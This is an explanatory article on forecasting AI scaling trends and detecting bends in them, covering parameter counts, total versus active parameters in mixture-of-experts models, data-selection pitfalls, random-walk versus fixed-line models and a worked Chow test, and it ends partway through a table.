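# Detecting and Anticipating Bends in AI Scaling Trends

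## Parameter counts and the other trends forecasters follow

AI scaling trends are patterns of growth in measurable features of AI systems, such as their size, the computation used to train them and their test scores. Several of these have grown by a roughly constant factor each year for years at a time, so much of AI forecasting consists of fitting a line to past growth and extending it. These forecasts fail when the growth rate changes, as it has at least once for the size of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

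The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts it at 1.8 trillion. By that estimate, growth had continued but far more slowly. A forecaster who assumed that the growth rate from GPT-1 to GPT-3 would hold until GPT-4's release would have predicted nearly six quadrillion parameters, some 3,000 times Erdil's figure.

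After GPT-4 the counts went down. Erdil estimated that the leading models of late 2024 had about 200 to 400 billion parameters.

### Lines on a logarithmic chart

On an ordinary chart tall enough to show GPT-4, the models of 2018 and 2019 all appear along the bottom edge. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant factor per year, makes a straight line on such a chart, and the line's slope is the number of OOMs gained per year.

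Many people find a doubling time easier to picture. Doubling is 0.30 of an OOM, so the doubling time in years is 0.30 divided by the slope. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is 0.4 OOM a year, or a doubling every nine months.

Here are eight flagship models. The last column is each model's height on a logarithmic chart, counted from GPT-1.

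| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | OOMs above GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | 0 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 3.4 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 3.7 |
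| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.5 |

The developers disclosed every parameter count except GPT-4's. Parameter counts grew by 1.6 OOM a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, doubling about every two months, and by 0.36 OOM a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every ten months. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model Meta had released at the time, but it has fewer parameters than PaLM, which came out two years earlier.

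Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend a structural break, as opposed to ordinary scatter around the line. A bend is a break in slope, after which growth is lastingly faster or slower. A level shift is a one-time jump or drop, after which growth may continue at the old rate. The two can look identical for a year or more. A forecaster who misses a tenfold drop stays off by a factor of ten, while one who misses a fall in slope from 0.4 to 0.2 OOM a year is off by a factor of only 1.6 after one year but ten after five, and the error keeps growing.

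### What "compute-optimal" means

Language models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more.

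In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, training text and compute increase. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text, fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher on about one token per parameter.

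Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in March 2022 by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The product of parameters and tokens is close to Gopher's, so the two models used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla, the smaller one, did better on most tests. Training is compute-optimal when the developer has chosen the model size and amount of text that give the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. This definition does not include the cost of running the model afterwards.

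### Three dates for one bend

The timing of the slowdown in parameter counts doesn't fit very well with the Chinchilla paper as its cause. In the table, the steep part of the climb ended with GPT-3 in 2020, almost two years before the paper. Gopher, which came 19 months after GPT-3, was only 1.6 times its size. Larger models also followed the paper. Google announced PaLM, nearly twice as big as Gopher, about a week after it came out, and GPT-4 is estimated to be more than three times the size of PaLM.

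The paper did change the training recipe, but with a lag. In Epoch AI's table of models' parameter counts and training text, BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from July 2022, had about two tokens per parameter, and GLM-130B, from August 2022, had three. Both models followed the old recipe, presumably because developers settle a model's design many months before release. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, had 22.

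The other candidate is 2023, when the counts fell. Erdil dates the reversal to that year and gives several reasons, the main one being the surge of paying users after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made models that are cheap to run more valuable. So a forecaster can defend dating the bend to 2020 for the change in growth rate, March 2022 for the discovery behind the new recipe, or 2023 for the fall in model size.

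### Past a trillion, with most of the model idle

The best evidence on size since then comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish parameters that anyone can count. Several now have a trillion or more. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, later reached 1.6 trillion. In July 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. According to its announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), one of the company's models was the largest open model in nine of the previous twelve months.

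The French company Mistral has also reached a trillion parameters. Mistral (2025) listed its Large 3 model, from December 2025, at 675 billion. The trillion-parameter Large 4 entered public preview on 6 October 2026, and Mistral published its weights later that month.

Nearly all of these are mixture-of-experts models. The developer divides much of the model into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. These models have two parameter counts, a total and a much smaller active count, and the two have followed very different trends.

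| Open-weight model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 670 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

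The active parameter count for Kimi K3 comes from Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and the one for Large 4 comes from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Kimi K3 has fewer active parameters than GPT-3, which used all 175 billion of its parameters on every token.

Training compute follows a model's active parameter count, but the amount of factual knowledge it holds seems to follow the total. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested open-weight models on obscure facts and found that, among mixture-of-experts models, the total count explained 79% of the variation in scores and the active count 51%.

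A new model name also does not always mean a new data point. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) dates the open weights to early November. Liu's *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline puts the model in the 3-trillion class, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. Someone compiling a data set carelessly would record a second model and round both up to 3 trillion.

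### Sizes that developers keep secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them. The most common method uses price and speed. Chips must read the active parameters from memory and compute with them to produce each token, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run, all else being equal. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

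Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs, with an Nvidia H200 chip assumed to cost $3 an hour, to estimate how fast and how cheaply scaled-down copies of GPT-4 could run. A copy about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o's speed and price, which suggests that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, though Erdil said this could easily be off by a factor of two. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at around 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens, Erdil guessed 400 billion.

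These estimates are quite uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows their profit margins, and the 1.8 trillion parameters used for comparison, GPT-4's count, is itself an estimate. The conclusion that models shrank is better supported than the individual numbers, because by the end of 2024 Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, with published counts of 123 billion and 70 billion, were beating the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall.

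Applying the method to 2026 models looks risky, though. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) lists its speed as 62 tokens a second. Erdil inferred 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost exactly the same price and speed, but K3 has seven times that many. Chips and serving software improved in between, and K3 leaves most of its parameters idle. A forecaster who used the 2024 method on a closed 2026 model could underestimate its size just as badly and have no way to notice.

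Li tried to find a better method by testing models on obscure facts. The reasoning was that a model has to store facts somewhere, so its recall of facts that can't be worked out from first principles should show how much storage it has. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and scored each answer +1 if right, 0 if the model declined and −1 if wrong. Li then fitted a line relating the average score to the logarithm of the parameter count for 89 open-weight models, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The main estimate was 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

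Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers on file. They also found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. This rule raises the scores of small models, which often guess wrong. By their calculation, models under a billion parameters score about 0.05 with the rule and −0.39 without it. The rule therefore narrows the range of scores among models of known size, so each extra point at the top adds far too many parameters to the estimate. Fixing both problems gave estimates of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Benjamin and Lawrence presented these figures to show how much the estimates depend on the choices behind them, not as the models' true sizes.

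Li accepted the criticism and posted results from further variations. Depending on the scoring rule and on which open models were used to set the line, the estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Given this spread, no single point estimate is honest," Li wrote, and conceded that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

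xAI is a partial exception to the secrecy, because Elon Musk, who runs it, announces sizes in public. According to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), the company finished training a model of 1.5 trillion parameters in June, about three times the size of the one then in use. In July Musk announced another of 2 trillion, as Jin (2026), in *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, reported for the Russian site iXBT. These are an executive's statements about weights that outsiders cannot count, but they are at least statements from someone in a position to know. The same cannot be said for the 10 trillion that an online leaker attributed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, which 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, passed on. It does not belong in a data set.

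### Whether growth has resumed

Parameter counts have kept growing among models whose size anyone can check. The largest open-weight model had 405 billion parameters in July 2024 and 2.8 trillion in July 2026, an increase of 0.42 OOM a year, or a doubling every eight or nine months. That is a little faster than the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

On a logarithmic chart, the two stretches form nearly parallel lines, with the later one about a tenth as high. The GPT-3 to GPT-4 line, extended to July 2026, reaches 29 trillion parameters. On this reading, 2020 was a bend and 2023 was a level shift, a drop after which growth returned to roughly its old rate.

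That picture is weak evidence, because it joins one company's closed models to other companies' open ones and each slope rests on only two points. Among the open-weight models in Epoch AI's table, growth did not slow. It ran at 0.18 OOM a year from BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters in July 2022, to Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion two years later, and then sped up. If we count only active parameters, though, the largest open models have shrunk since 2024.

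Parameter counts for the closed models are too uncertain to show whether the trend has bent. Estimates for GPT-5.5 alone range from 1.5 to 10.4 trillion parameters, a spread of 0.84 OOM, which equals two years of growth at the open models' pace. Uncertainty that large can hide a real bend or make one appear where none exists.

### Three other series

Parameter counts are a trend that has already broken. Forecasters now rely more on three others.

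Training compute has risen much more steadily than parameter counts. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. That is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every five months. Compute kept rising while parameter counts stalled. Meta released 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 nine months apart, and the Llama 3 version took about ten times the compute to train. Compute can still fall from one model to the next within a product line. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reported Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less compute in the initial training of GPT-5 than in that of its predecessor.

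The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what models can do, not the inputs used to build them. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) equates 8 points on this scale with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A steady trend on the index is a constant gain in points per year, which appears as a straight line on a chart with a linear scale, rather than a constant doubling time.

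The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve of success against human time. When METR first published the series in March 2025, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. The doubling time has shortened since, which would be an upward bend.

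## Choosing the data and defining ordinary growth

A forecaster can create or hide a bend by changing which models go into the data. For example, the main finding of a July 2022 study of parameter counts was that growth had sped up, even though the steep climb of the largest models had ended two years earlier with GPT-3.

### The parameter gap

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives the parameter counts of 238 machine learning systems built between the 1950s and 2022. Each system had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, wide recognition as historically important, a record on a relevant benchmark, or use in an important product such as a search engine. Of the 238 systems, 71 were language models, and the rest handled images, games and other tasks.

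The researchers fitted one line to the 109 systems up to 2018 and another to the 129 that followed. Size grew by 0.1 OOM a year before 2018 and by 0.9 OOM a year afterwards, so the doubling time fell from more than three years to about four months.

They also noticed that from 2020 on, many systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a cluster had more than 70 billion, with very few in between. They named this the parameter gap and fitted a separate line on each side of it.

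| Systems from 2018 to 2022 | Number | Growth, OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months |
| Below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | none |

Groups growing at 0.5 and zero can combine into 0.9 because the large systems only start to appear in 2020. A single line has to begin among the small systems of 2018 and end among a mixture that includes systems of 175 billion parameters and more, which makes it steeper than the trend in either group. The arrival of a new cluster therefore looks like faster growth.

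Splitting the data by size flattens both lines. A ceiling of 20 billion removes the biggest recent systems from the lower group, and a floor of 70 billion removes all but the largest early ones from the upper group. Growth in both groups was probably somewhat faster than the table shows. The named flagships support this, since growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was slow but not zero.

Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether chance could produce such a gap. They assumed that log size follows a straight line plus random scatter, and estimated the slope and scatter from the real data. In each run, they generated 238 simulated systems with the same release dates as the real ones and measured the widest empty band with at least ten systems on either side. From 10,000 runs, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000.

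The researchers were right to look for the widest band anywhere, because they had found theirs by looking at the chart. Their probability is harder to accept. Ten thousand runs are too few to measure an event that rare by counting, and they did not explain how they reached the figure. The simulation also used one growth rate for seventy years, although they had shown that growth sped up ninefold around 2018, so part of the mismatch may come from fitting the wrong line. When they repeated the simulation with only language models, where most of the gap lies, the probability was 0.02.

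The inclusion criteria made the gap look emptier than it was. The data set left out a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM because it held only the largest model from each paper. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, which met none of the criteria.

The researchers favoured two explanations. The first was that a model with more than about 20 billion parameters no longer fits on one machine for training, and splitting it across several takes so much engineering that it is only worthwhile for a much larger model. However, the practitioners they wrote to had not mentioned this as a major factor. They thought the second explanation was the best supported. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it had to build one at least as big, while everyone else kept to smaller models. They expected the gap to close within a couple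 of years, and Meta released LLaMA-65B, whose size fell within the gap, in February 2023.

The researchers reported an acceleration even though their own data showed that the largest models had almost stopped growing. Their conclusion noted that models above the gap showed no signs of growth and that the overall trend would probably follow. Extending the headline rate alone from PaLM's 540 billion parameters in April 2022 gives about 3.6 quadrillion parameters by July 2026, some 1,300 times the size of Kimi K3.

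### Total or active parameters

A forecaster first has to choose between counting total and active parameters, because the two can move in opposite directions. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the total for the largest open-weight model rose, while the active count fell by 0.30 OOM a year.

The total parameter count is the right one for stored facts, but training compute depends on the active count. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, part of the documentation for its database of models, gives the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, which are about two for running the model forwards and four for the backward pass used to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active experts count, so using Kimi K3's total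 in the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 27.

A parameter series becomes misleading when it switches from dense to mixture-of-experts models partway through. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, with 0.2 OOM more total parameters but 1.0 OOM fewer active ones. A chart of active parameters would show a sharp drop because developers had changed the design of their models.

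The 2022 study had the same problem on a smaller scale. Two early mixture-of-experts models, GShard and Switch, made language models above the gap appear to shrink over time. Without them, the trend is flat.

### Which models count

A study of notable models answers a different question from a study of the largest ones, and the definition of "notable" has changed. The 2022 study required 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page now requires more than 5,000 and has added a criterion for models that cost over a million dollars to train. Combining the old data with a fresh download therefore mixes models selected under different rules.

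Citations also take years to build up, so a small but influential model from last year may not yet qualify, though an equally influential one from 2018 does. The newest models therefore tend to be included because they were expensive or set records, which favours large models. This can bend the end of a trend line upwards even if developers have not changed their behaviour.

Forecasters who care about the largest systems use a frontier series, which keeps only the top models at each date. Different definitions of "top" give different results. In 2024 Epoch AI tried two definitions on the same training compute data, covering 2010 to May 2024. Its older rule counted a model as frontier if its log training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. Its newer rule counted a model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

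| Models included | Period | Growth in training compute a year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier, older rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Frontier, running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |

The confidence intervals for the growth rates under the two frontier rules do not overlap. Each interval accounts for the limited number of models but not for the choice of rule. Extrapolating the two rates for five years gives projections that differ by a factor of six.

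Epoch AI prefers the running top ten because outliers and models with little compute affect it less. The choice of ten hardly matters, since every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gave growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. Epoch AI defines the frontier as the top ten on its *AI Models* page but as the top five in its guide to the database fields. The first ten models in any data set are in the running top ten whatever their size, so the ranking should begin well before the period of interest.

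The strictest frontier series keeps only models larger than every earlier one. This rule is the most fragile, because one early outlier excludes every later model until a larger one appears. For example, Word2Vec, a language system that the 2022 study dates to 2014, had a version with about 10 billion parameters. It was essentially a huge table that assigned a list of numbers to each word, and the system used only a few rows at a time.

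Adding one unusual system, Word2Vec, to the list of flagship models creates a sharp bend if only models that set a new size record are kept. GPT-1 and GPT-2 drop out because both are smaller than Word2Vec, so the next record is T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019. The series is almost flat for five years, then grows by 2 OOM a year to reach GPT-3. Without Word2Vec, the same flagships show steady growth of about 1.6 OOM a year from 2018.

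Another limitation of record-setters is that a series of records can never go down. When the leading models became smaller in 2023, after GPT-4, a record-only series would have shown a long gap before the next point instead of a fall. To see the fall, a forecaster has to choose models by something other than size, such as benchmark scores, and then compare their sizes.

### Outliers and undisclosed sizes

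Villalobos and colleagues treated Word2Vec as an outlier because it is a different kind of system from a modern language model. Epoch AI left two game-playing AlphaGo systems out of its preferred fit to training compute because most of their compute went into simulating games. Both exclusions are defensible because they are based on the type of system. Removing a model because it lies far from the line is harder to defend, since the first models after a bend also lie far from the line.

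Missing data are a bigger problem than odd data. According to Epoch AI's guide to its database fields, the database had parameter counts for 64% of its 3,731 models and training compute for 38%. If developers left out sizes at random, the gaps would only make the trend less precise, but they are concentrated among the largest models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, found that reported parameter counts stayed near 1 trillion for three years while disclosure fell. That plateau could mean that models stopped growing or that developers stopped reporting the sizes of those that grew. Kimi K3 has since gone well past 1 trillion parameters.

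A forecaster can handle the missing sizes in three ways. The simplest is to leave out models with undisclosed sizes and describe the result as a trend among models with published sizes. The open-weight series is a trend of this kind.

Another is to include estimates along with their uncertainty. Epoch AI grades its records by confidence, and its 90% range runs from a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries to a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones, such as its estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A factor of 31 is 1.5 OOM, or about two years of growth in compute at the recent pace, so such a point does little to show when a trend bent. An estimating method's error on open models is a poor guide to its error on closed ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) held out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others, and 86% of the estimates were within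 a factor of three. For one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same approach gave estimates that differed more than sixfold.

The last option is to use lower bounds on model size. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measured how much well-known text each model could reproduce and used this to estimate its minimum size. By this measure, some developers' models grew a lot between generations, while others' stayed below a certain size. A rising lower bound only suggests growth, because a model with at least 1 trillion parameters may still be larger than a successor with at least 2 trillion.

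### A line with scatter

Once the data are fixed, the forecaster has to say what they would look like if nothing had changed. The usual description of ordinary growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with some scatter:

log₁₀(size) = a + b × t + noise

Here t is the release date, in years after some starting point, and the intercept a is the height of the line at that point. If t starts in June 2018 and the line passes through GPT-1, a is 8.07, the logarithm of 117 million. The slope b is the growth rate in OOM a year, and a bend is a lasting change in b. The noise is each model's distance above or below the line. Forecasters usually assume that it averages zero, has the same spread at every date, and is independent from one model to the next. They should fit the line to the logarithms, because a few giant models would dominate the fit of an exponential curve to the raw counts.

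The noisier the data, the larger a change must be before it can be detected, and broad data sets are very noisy. In the 2022 study's group below 20 billion parameters, the trend accounted for only a quarter of the variation in log size. If the release dates were spread evenly over the four years, that implies scatter of about 1 OOM, so a system ten times smaller than the line predicts would not be unusual. The best argument for using a frontier series is that its scatter is much smaller.

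### Shocks that last

The straight line rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. If one model comes out unusually small, the next is as likely as ever to be back on the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each value starts from the previous one:

log size now = log size last year + b + shock

The drift b plays the same role as the slope. But a bad year lowers all later values, because the next year's growth starts from the lower level. After several years, the series equals its starting value plus b for each year plus the sum of all the shocks so far.

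How to interpret a dip depends on this difference. Suppose a frontier series has one model a year, growth has been 0.5 OOM a year, and the noise or shock has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. Three models in a row then each fall 0.4 OOM below the old trend line.

Under the fixed line, the three shortfalls are independent. The probability of one model falling that low is about 2.3%, and of three in a row about 1 in 85,000, so it is sensible to conclude that the line itself has moved. Under the random walk, one bad year explains all three. The first model fell short by 0.4 OOM, and the other two grew from that lower level at the usual 0.5 OOM a year, so the growth rate has not changed and there is no bend to report. A year that bad has a probability of 2.3%, and the chance of at least one in ten years is about one in five.

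The two descriptions also imply very different forecast errors. Even if a forecaster knew the growth rate exactly, the typical error ten years ahead would be 0.2 OOM (a factor of 1.6) for the line and 0.63 OOM (a factor of 4.3) for the random walk.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They pretended to stand at each past date, estimated the drift from the previous five years, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The random walk was more accurate on average than a fixed line, especially over short horizons. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of years used to estimate the drift and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

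K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulation of future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. With five years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the two terms are equal. Errors fell as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tried, which suggests the growth rates were fairly stable. Their data do include some structural breaks, but these were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts.

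That result supports the random walk as a default for AI trends, though not very strongly. The data are costs of physical products, and the researchers had dropped 13 technologies with no significant improvement. A model's size is also more of a choice than the cost of a chemical. A developer can release a small model this year and a huge one the next, as with scatter around a fixed line. But a change of training recipe lasts, as changes in a random walk do.

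Statistical tests can in principle tell a fixed line from a random walk, but most of Farmer and Lafond's series were much too short for such tests to work, and the AI series are no longer than theirs. A deeper problem is that a missed break makes a fixed line look like a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that if a series follows a line with one break, the standard tests cannot reject the random walk, even with unlimited data. Perron then allowed for a level shift, a drop at the crash of 1929, in 14 long-run American economic series and could reject the random walk for 11 of them. For postwar output, he allowed for a bend, a change of slope in 1973, and again rejected the random walk.

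Perron had chosen the break dates in hindsight. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, instead estimated them from the data. This weakened the evidence against a random walk for many of the series but strengthened it for several. Forecasters face a circular problem, because how they describe ordinary growth affects whether a break shows up, and the presence of a break affects which description seems to fit.

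With a short series, it is practical to run both and see whether the conclusion changes. It doesn't change for the fall in model sizes after GPT-4. By the end of 2024, the leading models were 1.3 to 1.6 OOM below the extended line from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on Erdil's estimates. Ordinary shocks of 0.2 OOM a year would typically add up to less than 0.3 OOM in that time. The choice matters most for small, recent dips, which are the ones forecasters argue about.

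### Errors that run together

So far, both descriptions have assumed that each piece of noise or shock is independent of the one before, which is often false. When errors are positively autocorrelated, a value above the trend tends to be followed by another, so a forecaster has less evidence than the same number of independent data points would provide.

Farmer and Lafond found this in their technology costs. They changed the random walk so that 63% of each year's shock recurred the following year, a figure they chose to match the observed forecast errors. A shock of 1 then adds up to 1.63 over two years. A forecaster who assumes independent shocks looks only at the year-to-year changes and underestimates the shocks' total effect. The squared errors are about twice as large as expected, so the confidence interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. The 63% is uncertain, because averaging the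 estimates for individual technologies gave only 25%.

Fixed lines have the same problem. The 2022 study's line for all systems after 2018 had a slope of 0.9 OOM a year and accounted for 31% of the variation among 129 systems. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would be about 0.7 to 1.1. If each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the 129 systems would carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Someone who uses too narrow an interval is more likely to mistake ordinary wandering for a bend.

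AI models are likely to be correlated because companies build new models on their previous ones and copy their rivals' recipes. BLOOM and GLM-130B, for example, copied the pre-Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Epoch AI calculated the confidence intervals in the compute table with a bootstrap, refitting the trend to many random resamples of the data. Resampling models one at a time treats them as independent. Related models stay together if whole developers or whole years are resampled instead, which usually gives wider intervals.

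### What to fix in writing

The number of reasonable choices is large enough that someone who makes them after seeing the chart can usually get the answer they want. Before running any test, the forecaster should write down:

- The quantity. For parameter counts, keep total and active parameters in separate series and never join them.
- The source and the date of the download, with the inclusion rules in force on that date.
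- The rule for the frontier, including what it ranks models by, how many it keeps and when the ranking starts.
- What counts as a new model, so that a version with further training, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not count twice.
- The kinds of system to leave out, with a reason that does not depend on how far they lie from the line.
- The treatment of undisclosed sizes: leave them out, use estimates with their error ranges, or use lower bounds.
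- The description of ordinary growth, either a fixed line or a random walk, and whether the verdict has to hold under both.
- The allowance for correlated errors, such as resampling by developer.
- The smallest change in slope worth calling a bend, in OOM a year, and how long it has to last.
- One or two alternative choices to run as well, such as a top five in place of a top ten, with a promise to report the results even if they disagree.

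## Testing past data for a break

After choosing the data and a description of ordinary growth, a forecaster has to decide whether to fit one line to the whole series or two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when growth never changed, because each has to follow only its own stretch of the data. A test for a break therefore checks whether the second line improves the fit by more than would be expected from chance.

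### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It needs a break date that the forecaster has fixed without looking at the data. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula, which takes three steps to apply:

1. Fit one line to all the models. Square each model's distance from the line and add up the squares. The total is the residual sum of squares, R₁.
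2. Split the models at the chosen date, fit a separate line to each part, and add the two residual sums of squares to get R₂.
3. Compute F = [(R₁ − R₂) / k] ÷ [R₂ / (n − 2k)], where n is the number of models and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A trend line has two, its height and its slope.

The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the second is the remaining scatter. If there was no break, both brackets measure the same noise and F is near 1. The forecaster reports a break when F is above a critical value, usually set so that F would exceed it only 5% of the time without a break.

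The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and uses eight flagship models from GPT-1 to Llama 3.1 405B. It takes the logarithm of each parameter count, dates each model to the nearest month, and puts the break after GPT-3.

| Fit | Models | Slope, OOM a year | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 8 | 0.59 | 3.716 |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.0385 |
| Gopher to Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.3558 |

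R₂ is the sum of the last two figures, 0.394. The improvement per extra coefficient is (3.716 − 0.394) / 2 = 1.661, the remaining scatter per spare data point is 0.394 / 4 = 0.0986, and their ratio, F, is 16.8. The 5% critical value for two extra coefficients and four spare data points is 6.9. If there were no break, F would reach 16.8 about 1.1% of the time.

The 1.1% depends on the assumption that the series follows a fixed line with independent scatter of the same size throughout. But in this example the scatter is about 0.14 OOM before the break and 0.42 OOM after it. Casini and Perron (2018) warn in their survey, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, that a change in the amount of scatter can badly distort a test for a change in slope. They also describe a version of the test, by Perron and Yabu, whose false alarm rate stays nearly the same whether the series is a fixed line or a random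 walk.

### What the choice of models does to the result

The list of eight models could easily have been different. A forecaster might leave out Llama 3.1 405B because it was smaller than some earlier models, and another might add Kimi K3. Estimates of GPT-4's size also differ. In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) used OpenAI's reported training budget of $100 million and the Chinchilla recipe to estimate between 369 and 520 billion parameters. The table shows the Chow test repeated with each of these changes.

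| Change to the list | Slope after GPT-3, OOM a year | F | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
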